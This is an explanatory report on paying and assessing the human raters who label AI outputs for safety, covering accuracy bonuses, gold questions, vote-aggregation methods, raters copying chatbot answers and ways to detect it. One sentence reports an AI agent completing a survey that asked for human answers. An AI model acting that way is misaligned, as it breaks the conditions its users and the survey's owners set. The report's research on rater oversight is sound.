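In an experiment published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied how much people earned for putting shuffled traffic-camera photographs back in order. The pictures were taken two seconds apart, so the order was hard to tell when cars were barely moving. The Penn Gazette reported after a talk by Watts that people at the higher of three pay levels did more work, but their accuracy did not measurably improve, and those who were doing badly produced more bad work. The published experiment paid a fixed amount for each completed task, although the Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, so higher pay mainly gave people a reason to do more tasks.

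Ho and colleagues tested bonuses that depended on quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 typos. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents, and some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Offering this bonus raised the average number of typos found by 1.3. An unconditional $1 bonus raised it by the same amount but cost more, since the employer paid each worker $1.50 instead of an average of $0.97.

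The unconditional payment probably worked because workers feared the employer would reject poor work and pay nothing. When the instructions guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found even one typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos, so the vague threat of rejection was about as effective as a dollar.

In follow-up tests, the size of the bonus mattered more than the exact pass mark. A 5-cent bonus did not help. Workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, with most of the gain coming before the bonus reached $1. Ho and colleagues suggest that Shaw's 3-cent bonuses had weak results because they were too small. Pass marks of 25% and 75% of the typos others had found worked about equally well, but requiring all of them produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers told to find "at least 5" typos found 1.9 fewer than those asked for 25%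 of what others found, although the two targets were nearly the same. Workers given the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe because they didn't know how many typos existed.

The money for a bonus could instead pay for more workers. The performance bonus cost an average of 47 cents per worker, almost enough to hire a second proofreader at the base rate. If each proofreader independently found 60% of the 20 typos, the second would catch an average of 4.8 that the first missed, while the bonus added 1.3. Proofreaders tend to miss the same hard typos, so the second would catch fewer than 4.8, but the number could be much lower and still exceed 1.3.

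Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks, each with a $1 bonus:

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Spotting differences between 20 pairs of pictures | Yes, by 0.17 pairs a minute | More pairs correct |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No | No significant effect |

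Workers copying handwriting were already 95% accurate without a bonus, so there was little left to improve. The speech task left more room for improvement, with accuracy at only 75%, but the chance to earn a dollar apparently didn't help people make out words they couldn't otherwise understand.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay, in which the employer checks whether people who spend longer do better work. This wouldn't prove that extra time improves the work, because slower workers may also be more conscientious or more able, but it would still be useful for safety labels. A pilot with the warfarin reply might show no benefit from extra time if raters can only reread the text, and a large benefit if they can open a drug-interaction website.

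### Paying people to judge the news

Two sets of experiments on news stories come closer to the work of judging whether a chatbot's claim is true, and their results differ.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 462 Americans 16 political headlines, half of them false. A bonus of up to $1 for correct answers raised the average score from 10.43 to 11.01. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines that favoured the opposing party. Participants judged 38% of these to be true without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus also improved accuracy in three more experiments.

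People might have been telling the researchers what they thought a fact-checker would say. To test this, Rathje and colleagues gave another group a short text about the value of accuracy and promised them feedback on their answers but no bonus. Acceptance of true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for people who were paid. Money may have weakened a bias that people could partly overcome without pay.

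Adding a bonus for something other than accuracy can cancel this benefit. In one experiment, some participants earned money first for picking out headlines their own party would like, and then for accuracy. They were not significantly more accurate than people who earned no bonus. A rater who must guess what a reviewer wants before judging whether a reply is safe may be in a similar position.

Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, found no significant gain in accuracy from paying for correct answers. Their 662 participants judged 18 news items for $3, and half could earn another 20 cents for each correct answer. Accuracy was 53.6% without the bonus and 54.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying $1 per correct answer in a follow-up made no significant difference either.

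Some participants could also press a button to see a professional fact-checker's verdict on up to nine items. This raised accuracy to 72.1% even without a bonus. These participants used the button on about 40% of items. If they got all of those right and 53.6% of the others, they would average 72.2%, so the verdicts could explain almost the whole gain. The bonus did not lead people to press the button more often, although that would have been an easy way to earn more.

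The two projects probably got different results because different things held people back. Rathje's participants knew enough to recognise some true headlines but resisted those that helped the other side. Most people in the second project seem to have been close to guessing, and paying them couldn't give them the facts they lacked. Collins, in *Incentives*, describes a similar limit in a laboratory study with very large stakes. Participants took about 40% longer to answer but improved little, and the researchers thought some problems were beyond the participants' problem-solving skills.

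### Studies that barely describe their incentives

Results like these are hard to combine because researchers set incentives in very different ways. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online participants made decisions with help from an AI system. Of these, 83 reported the base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight did not report any information about incentives. Only 12 discussed the incentives' possible effects, and five discussed how they explained the incentives to participants.

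Most researchers set pay by rule of thumb and gave no reason for the amounts. Participants in one study earned $1 plus a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%, while those in another earned $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correct label. If participants were careful in the first study and careless in the second, a reader couldn't tell whether the task or the pay caused the difference. Results were mixed in the few studies that deliberately varied rewards. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another, the amount at stake did not affect their trust in it.

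Some researchers told participants one payment rule and followed another, as Shaw's team had done. In one study, participants read that at least the top half would earn $2 for thorough work, but everyone received it. Participants lose nothing by this, but an employer can't do it for long with regular raters, because they compare their pay.

### Measuring skill with gold questions

An employer that wants to select raters has to measure their skill first. It can count correct answers on gold questions, but short tests are unreliable. A rater who is 80% accurate has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right, which, taken at face value, would suggest an accuracy of 90% or more.

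A common correction is to pull each rater's score toward the pool's average. If that average is 80%, the employer might add 20 imaginary answers, 16 of them correct, to everyone's record. A rater with 18 out of 20 correct then has 34 out of 40, which lowers their score from 90% to 85%. The imaginary answers affect the score less as the rater gives more real ones.

A single accuracy figure also hides which kind of mistake a rater makes, and this matters most when harmful replies are rare. The employer should therefore record the share of harmful replies each rater catches and the share of safe replies they wrongly flag.

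### Measuring skill without an answer key

Employers can also estimate skill when they have no reference answers. The standard method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 as a way to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients. A computer does the following:

1. It gives each item a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of raters who marked it so.
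2. It treats those probabilities as true and works out how often each rater catches harmful items and wrongly flags safe ones.
3. It recalculates each item's probability, giving more weight to raters who now look reliable.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method works because good raters agree with each other more often than poor ones do. Take a simple case in which a pharmacist, a nurse and a layperson label the same replies, each equally accurate on harmful and safe ones. Let *e* be a rater's accuracy doubled, minus 1, so that a perfect rater has an *e* of 1 and a coin-flipper 0. If two raters make their mistakes independently, then

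2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = *e*<sub>1</sub> × *e*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose the pharmacist agrees with the nurse on 74% of items and with the layperson on 66%, and the nurse and the layperson agree on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the pharmacist's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of the pharmacist's *e*. So *e* is 0.8 and the pharmacist is 90% accurate. The same steps, which don't require knowing any correct answers, give 80% for the nurse and 70% for the layperson.

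The result depends heavily on the raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose the nurse and the layperson overlook the same drug interactions, so that they agree on 80% of items instead of 62%, and nothing else changes. The calculation would then estimate accuracy at 97% for the nurse, 82% for the layperson and 75% for the pharmacist, making the best of the three raters look like the worst. A few gold questions on specialist subjects would reveal the error.

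Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each item has a correct answer. It would treat a devout rater's minority view of the joke about religion as a series of mistakes and give it less and less weight. Liu and colleagues' repeated-question check is fairer for preference items because it compares raters only with themselves.

### Choosing and weighting raters

Suppose half of an employer's applicants are 90% accurate and the other half 70%. A label from a random applicant is right 80% of the time. The employer gives everyone 20 gold questions and keeps those who get at least 17 right. About 87% of the better group and 11% of the weaker group pass, and those who pass average 88% accuracy. That eight-point gain is slightly larger than the one Ho's $1 bonus produced, though the applicants in this example are hypothetical. The gain also lasts as long as the raters stay, while the employer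 has to pay a bonus again for every batch. However, the employer has to turn away half of its applicants.

Testing raters' knowledge helps more in some real pools than in others. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students predicted the winners of 216 American football games. A majority vote of all the students was right 53.9% of the time. Counting only the students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz raised this to 59.0%. For 110 American election races, selecting participants by a political quiz hardly improved the majority vote, perhaps because the quiz was so easy that 116 of the 309 participants got every question right.

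Asking people how much they know is a poor substitute for a test. In the election study, the majority answer among people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" was right on 77.3% of races, slightly below the 79.1% for everyone. General abilities can also predict performance. *Is this real?*, a study of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images and videos), found that people with more internet skills and stronger analytical thinking were better at telling fake videos from real ones. An employer would still do better to test people on the kind of reply they will label.

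An employer can also keep every rater and give the better ones more weight. If raters err independently and are equally accurate on harmful and safe replies, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *a* is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). This is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 1.39 at 80%, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. In the earlier example, the nurse and the layperson would have a combined weight of 2.23 and barely outvote the pharmacist, whose weight is 2.20. If the pharmacist were 95% accurate, the pharmacist's weight would be 2.94, enough to outvote the two of them together.

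### What a majority vote adds

Aggregation can improve labels even when no rater becomes more careful or more skilled. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942.

The table shows how often a majority is right at other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy of each rater | Three raters | Five raters | Nine raters |
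|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

A majority vote of three raters who are each 80% accurate is about as accurate as one rater at 90%, which is why a filtered crowd can match individual specialists on medical images. Individual accuracy still matters because voting magnifies gains in it. If a bonus raised each of five raters from 80% to 86%, the majority's error rate would fall from 5.8% to 2.2%. But voting also magnifies errors when most raters are wrong (first row).

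In practice some items are much harder than others, and raters get the same ones wrong. Suppose 15% of replies resemble the warfarin one, and a rater has only a 20% chance of labeling these correctly, compared with about 90.6% for the rest. Each rater is still 80% accurate overall. A majority of five is right on 99% of the ordinary replies but only 6% of the difficult ones, so its overall accuracy is 85% instead of 94%. A thousand raters would do no better, because those who missed the drug interaction would still outvote the few who knew about it.

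*Is this real?* found that people tended to accept deepfake images as real. Adding more people with the same tendency would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to select an informed minority's answer over the majority's. The employer collects the same answers and predictions as for the Bayesian truth serum, but uses them to choose a label instead of to set pay. The chosen label is the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another one.

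The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this expect many others to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average prediction of how many people will say yes is therefore too high, and "no" is more popular than predicted.

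For the warfarin reply, suppose 30 of 100 raters enter "harmful" and predict, on average, that 35% of raters will do so. The other 70 enter "safe" and predict, on average, that 10% will enter "harmful". The actual share who enter "harmful" is 30%, which is higher than the average prediction of 17.5%, so the rule selects "harmful", whereas a majority vote would have approved the reply.

Weighting votes by confidence would not reliably fix the problem, because people who are wrong can be just as sure as people who are right. Prelec and colleagues proved that no rule based only on votes and stated confidence can always find the correct answer, since two questions can produce the same votes and confidence but have opposite correct answers.

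Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions given to Mechanical Turk workers. The art test is the most relevant to rare harms. The average art professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work expensive, but the professionals' majority vote was right about such works only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive art is rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for each person. In the same way, raters who know that most chatbot replies are safe may outvote those who correctly flag a harmful one.

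Later results were less impressive. When Rutchick and colleagues applied the rule to all the students' football predictions, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among students who did well on the quiz, the rule was right 60.2% of the time and the majority 59.0%. Among basketball fans, the figures were 67.3% and 65.9%. Choosing knowledgeable people improved the football predictions far more than changing the voting rule did. The rule works only if at least a minority of raters knows the answer. If none of them has heard that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, no voting rule can recover that fact from their labels.

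Small panels cause a further problem for safety labels. Suppose raters wrongly mark 10% of safe replies "harmful" and correctly predict that share. On a panel of five, even one "harmful" label is 20% of the vote, which exceeds the predicted 10%, so the rule would label the reply harmful. This would happen to 41% of safe replies. An employer could instead use the rule only on replies that already have dozens of labels, or ask a specialist when a minority is larger than predicted.

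## What happens when raters let an AI do the labelling?

Combining labels only helps if they come from different people's judgments. A rater who pastes the warfarin reply into a chatbot and enters its answer adds nothing that the employer couldn't have got from the chatbot directly. If five raters do this with the same chatbot, the employer has in effect collected one label.

Raters can have a strong financial incentive to let an AI do their work. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for money, such as adding numbers and copying out distorted text. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model's answers were worth far more than they cost to generate. One of the cheapest models got 78% of its answers right and cost about three cents per 20 questions, for which a person could have earned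 up to $5.

### How many people do it

The best figures come from written answers, because copied text leaves traces. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted text for every written question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98%, so requiring a high rating did little to screen out such participants on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some people were running several accounts.

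Other estimates for Prolific are higher. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that about a third of 161 workers used AI to summarise scientific abstracts in 2023, a tedious job that chatbots do easily. Stanford's business school reported that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI for at least some of their survey answers. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI use has fallen.

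Some raters may soon hand the whole job to an agent, a program that reads the page and fills it in. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, said that his company had tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in that result, and testing for agents does not detect people who paste in a chatbot's answers themselves.

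None of these studies measured AI use on labels that raters enter with a click. AI use could be less common there, because clicking "safe" at random is even quicker than asking a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found weak evidence of this. Only 67% of the participants they flagged passed a multiple-choice reading question, compared with 91% of the others, although the chatbots they tried all answered it correctly. The flagged participants had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

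### Asking people not to

Asking workers directly not to use AI seems to help. In a second experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro made this request to some of them and showed them the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to summarise the abstract "in your own words" made no significant difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is less reliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

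On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people to agree to work without AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of the 50 who got no such request. That difference could be due to chance, but the request costs nothing. Asking for human answers also stopped some AI agents. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times to fill in a survey that asked for them, while Perplexity's agent completed it seven times.

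Technical barriers had a worse side effect. People who wanted to finish without thinking gave useless answers instead of using AI. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies, and at least 27.5% still appeared to use AI.

Nobody yet knows how pay affects raters' decisions to use AI. A bonus for accuracy might make them more careful, or it might lead them to use a chatbot that is more accurate than they are. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a trial to test this, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They planned to vary the base pay, bonus, technical barriers and penalties for about 4,000 people, with data labelling among the tasks. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

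### Dismissals among ChatGPT raters

In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it got people removed faster than anything else. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, whose contracts forbid raters from using AI.

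Senior contractors have to judge for themselves whether a rater has used AI. One document tells them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. The document also forbids them to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide their use of AI.

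These accounts show that some raters of a leading chatbot use AI and that vendors punish it, but they come from a few anonymous workers and can't show how often it happens. The signs reviewers look for are also of limited use. Dashes and repeated words may give away a written critique, but they don't appear in a numerical score. Speed is a doubtful clue because the people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. When two members of the research team judged the survey answers by reading them, a fifth of the people they suspected showed no other evidence of AI use. A vendor that relies on such signs will sometimes dismiss the wrong people, and a rater who never learns the reason can't contest it.

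A ban on AI also would not have stopped Cox's fourth contractor, who admitted to random answers and sabotage. An employer would have got better labels if that contractor had copied them from an AI.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Suppose an AI labels replies correctly 90% of the time, and a rater can either copy its answer or check it. Checking takes effort worth 10 cents to the rater and raises accuracy to 95%. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct label, checking raises the rater's chance of earning it by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $0.10 / 0.05 = $2 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is already right 99% of the time and checking raises that to 99.5%, the bonus must be at least $0.10 / 0.005 = $20.

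The table shows what this costs for 1,000 labels. In every row, checking catches half of the AI's mistakes and the raters' effort is worth $100.

| AI alone | With checking | Smallest bonus per correct label | Total bonuses | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | $2 | $1,900 | 50 |
| 99% | 99.5% | $20 | $19,900 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | $200 | $199,900 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of this money goes to answers the AI would have got right anyway. A fine of $20 per mistake would give raters the same incentive at a far lower cost, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

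Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turned this into a general result. Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *q* the share of its errors that a rater catches, which rises with effort. The final label is then correct with probability

1 − *p*(1 − *q*).

Effort can therefore raise accuracy by at most *p*, which shrinks as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the average payment needed to keep raters working grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Under any other rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never makes pay negative, the required payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, though perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. The result covers random checks and ordinary gold questions as well as payments for each label. Gold questions work especially badly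 if the employer picks the items on which a reward model is most certain, because a chatbot will usually get those right too.

The general result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows its AI is 99% accurate can design a cheaper rule. For example, it could give a rater 10,000 labels, have an expert check 100 of them at random and pay a bonus only if all 100 are correct. A rater who copies everything passes 37% of the time, and one who checks everything passes 61% of the time. Checking 10,000 labels takes effort worth $1,000, so the bonus must be about $4,170 to make checking worthwhile, and the employer pays an average of 25 cents per label instead of $19.90. But careful raters miss the bonus 39% of the time, and if the AI improves to 99.9%, the expert has to check 1,000 labels to get the same effect.

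### Planting the AI's mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy for employers that give raters an AI assistant, which suggests a label for each item. On a small share of items, called sentinel tasks, the employer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus to raters who correct it. As with gold questions, this works only if raters can't tell which items are sentinel tasks.

Let *ρ* be the share of sentinel tasks and *b* the bonus. In the simplest version of the model, the rater chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, catches a share *e* of the wrong suggestions, and bears a cost of *e*²/2. The rater expects to gain *ρbe* − *e*²/2, which is highest when

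*e* = *ρb*.

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's natural error rate. In the earlier example, checking costs 10 cents and catches half of all errors. If 5% of the items are sentinel tasks, checking is worthwhile when 0.05 × 0.5 × *b* is at least 10 cents, so the bonus *b* must be at least $4. With a $4 bonus, the employer pays an average of only 10 cents in bonuses per label, whether the AI is right 90% or 99.9% of the time.

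The employer can create sentinel tasks by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. If the assistant once suggested "safe" for the warfarin reply and a pharmacist overruled it, the employer can show that suggestion to other raters. Real mistakes are harder to recognise than invented ones, but the employer may have few of them.

If raters can tell exactly which items are sentinel tasks, they have no reason to check the others. Partial suspicion does less harm, because a rater's incentive to check an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel task. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, their method still did better than the alternatives when raters underestimated that chance by a fifth.

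The proof also makes several assumptions that safety labelling may not satisfy:

- Raters who try hard enough catch every mistake. A rater with no medical training might read the warfarin reply carefully and still accept "safe".
- Raters never change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. With only two labels, someone who reversed every suggestion unread would collect every $4 bonus, an average of 20 cents per label. The employer therefore also needs ordinary gold questions, which such a rater would fail.
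- Raters use only the assistant they are given. Someone with another chatbot open could ask it for a second opinion and look closely only where the two disagree, which would reveal most of the altered suggestions.

The last problem is probably the most serious, since many raters already use their own chatbots. Yin and colleagues suggest that employers who don't control the AI should choose items it gets wrong. These items get harder to find as models improve, and adding them makes the batch less typical.

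The method was tested on data from an American election survey and from protein research. To estimate an average or a ratio with a given precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But the raters were simulated and chose their effort by the theory's formula. The tests therefore show how much an employer could save if people behave as the theory predicts. No experiment has yet paid people this way.

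### When two raters copy the same model

A simpler problem with paying for agreement is that two raters who copy the same chatbot agree with each other. Correlated agreement doesn't fix this, for the same reason that it fails when raters all judge replies by length. In the earlier batch with 10% harmful replies, two honest raters who are 90% accurate average 0.115 points, while two who copy an equally accurate chatbot average 0.295.

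Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score only the agreement that remains after accounting for the AI's answers. The method works as follows:

1. The employer asks a chatbot to label the items.
2. It sorts the items into groups by the chatbot's label, such as "harmful" and "safe".
3. It applies correlated agreement within each group, so the matches it subtracts come from items that the chatbot labelled the same way.

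Within the "safe" group, two raters who copy that chatbot enter "safe" for every item. Their labels match whether they are compared on the same item or on different items, so they score zero. If two pharmacists both mark the warfarin reply "harmful" when the chatbot called it safe, their labels for that reply match each other but not the labels for most other replies in the group, so they earn a point.

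If the chatbot and the honest raters are all 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, honest raters average about 0.07 points per item. If the chatbot is 99% accurate, honest raters average 0.012, because people can rarely add anything to its answer. The employer would have to pay about six times as much per point to give the same reward, so this method also gets more expensive as AI improves. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, the agreement left over may no longer reflect the truth.

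They tested the method on two sets of labels from real workers. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited on Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied an AI, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater. A useless method would do so half the time. These are the averages when the copiers used GPT-4:

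| Labels | Simple matching | Dawid and Skene's method | Correlated agreement | Accounting for AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better reply | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method was only slightly better than correlated agreement on the social media comments, but much better and more dependable on the chatbot replies. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, it scored 0.77 or lower, while correlated agreement scored 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when the cheaters didn't use AI, and it also works well when there are few copiers or the copiers all use different models.

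The strongest version of the theory assumes that the employer's AI labels explain nearly all of the connection between any two labels that raters copy from an AI, and between copied labels and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five models and found it too strong. Even after they accounted for one answer from a model, two other answers from that model still tended to match.

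A weaker assumption held up better. It requires that, after accounting for the AI's answers, two honest raters agree with each other more than a copier agrees with either an honest rater or another copier. This was generally true when the employer used the same model as the copiers. An employer that doesn't know which model they used can calculate a score using each likely model and keep the lowest.

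Under the weaker assumption, the method protects against raters who answer some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. It doesn't protect against someone who reads every reply, also asks a chatbot, and enters "harmful" if either they or the chatbot would label it that way. That person has done the work, though, so an employer may not mind much. The bigger limitation is that the cheaters were simulated and the models are now old. Nobody in the tests was paid according to these scores either, so the results show that the method can detect copying but not that it would discourage it.

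### When the employer supplies the suggestions

Some employers show raters an AI-suggested label to accept or change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people on Prolific, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations about subjects such as vaccination and housing. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by an AI, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

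The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of excerpts, people who worked alone took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds. Part of the difference may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they were no more likely to pass questions that tested basic understanding.

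The raters also accepted the AI's suggestions often enough to change the overall mix of labels significantly. The excerpts had no single correct reading, so the experiment can't show whether the labels became better or worse. But when Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade the AI that had suggested them, its measured performance rose significantly.

### A bonus for working without the AI

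An employer could pay raters extra for using their own judgment. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows why a sensible person might follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 70% of the time, and a correct answer pays 6 pence. If working alone takes effort worth 2 pence, the rater expects 0.8 × 6 − 2 = 2.8 pence from working alone and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 pence from following the AI. A bonus of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 pence for each correct answer reached alone would cover the effort, and the rater would then do best by choosing the more accurate option.

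In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted that answer or picked one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had picked it themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had picked it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

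| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | Picked the same answer as the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 17.3% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they used a weighted test that seems to overstate the evidence. With only 60 people in each group, even the seven-point gain on pictures where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance, according to a rough calculation from the reported effect sizes.

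The last column shows how people can game such a bonus. Some of those matches must be honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they answered for themselves only to collect the extra money, even when they already agreed with the AI. Paying the bonus only where the AI was unsure reduced this behaviour but didn't stop it. An employer could do more by hiding the AI's suggestion until the rater has entered a label, although raters could still ask their own chatbot. Paying the bonus only where the AI is unsure also misses its confident mistakes, which might include calling the warfarin reply safe.

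### Labels that are meant to check an AI

How much copying matters depends on what the labels are for. If an employer only wants correct labels, a rater who has never heard of warfarin gives a better answer by copying a chatbot that knows about the drug. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro found that the summaries they attributed to AI kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for those written by people. The summaries attributed to AI were also more alike, which is a drawback if the employer wants to know how people's opinions differ. An employer that is happy with a chatbot's labels can get them directly for much less money.

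Copying does the most damage when the labels are meant to test an AI, because those labels are useful only if they reveal its errors. Suppose an AI grader judges 1,000 replies and gets 50 wrong. Independent raters who are 90% accurate would disagree with it on about 45 of those 50, and on 95 others where the raters are mistaken. An expert could then review the 140 disputed replies and find most of the grader's errors. If 60% of the labels were copied from the same model, only 56 replies would be disputed, and those would include only 18 of the grader's errors. Agreement between the grader and the raters would rise from 86% to 94%, even though the grader was no more accurate.

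Paying raters for accuracy can't correct this if the reference answers also come from copied labels. A rater who notices the danger in the warfarin reply would then lose money for flagging the mistake that the developer hired people to find. A different chatbot would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

The developer can protect a small part of the work more strictly than the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and the locked browsers some universities use for exams. Both are intrusive, and a rater can still get round them by using a phone. They would be easier to justify for a few hundred replies used to decide whether a grader is safe to use than for every label a company buys.

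## How accurate are crowd labels of AI outputs in safety evaluation?

Developers who use human labels to decide whether an automated grader is safe to use need to know how often those labels are right. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. When harmful outputs are rare, raters who are right 95% of the time can still be wrong about five out of six outputs they label "harmful". On some conversations, a large crowd and a trained expert also reach opposite conclusions.

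### Accurate by which standard?

An accurate label may match a fact, as with the warfarin reply. It may instead match the judgment of the experts who wrote a rule, or the opinion of the people whose values count, as with the joke about religion. Some facts only become available later, such as whether a share price collapsed after a chatbot called it safe.

These standards can conflict. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the United States, 123 raters labelled every conversation, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. A safety expert at the company also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the result.

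The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Each conversation had about a hundred raters, so chance explains little of the disagreement, and hiring more raters wouldn't remove it. The raters may have missed subtle harms, or they may have sincerely disagreed with the company's policy. A developer that wants its policy enforced should count the 30% as misses, but one that wants to know what users object to might conclude that its policy is stricter than its users' own standards.

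### When one reply in a hundred is harmful

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and a rater labels both harmful and safe replies correctly 95% of the time. The rater catches 95 of the harmful replies but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 590 "harmful" labels, or 16%, are correct.

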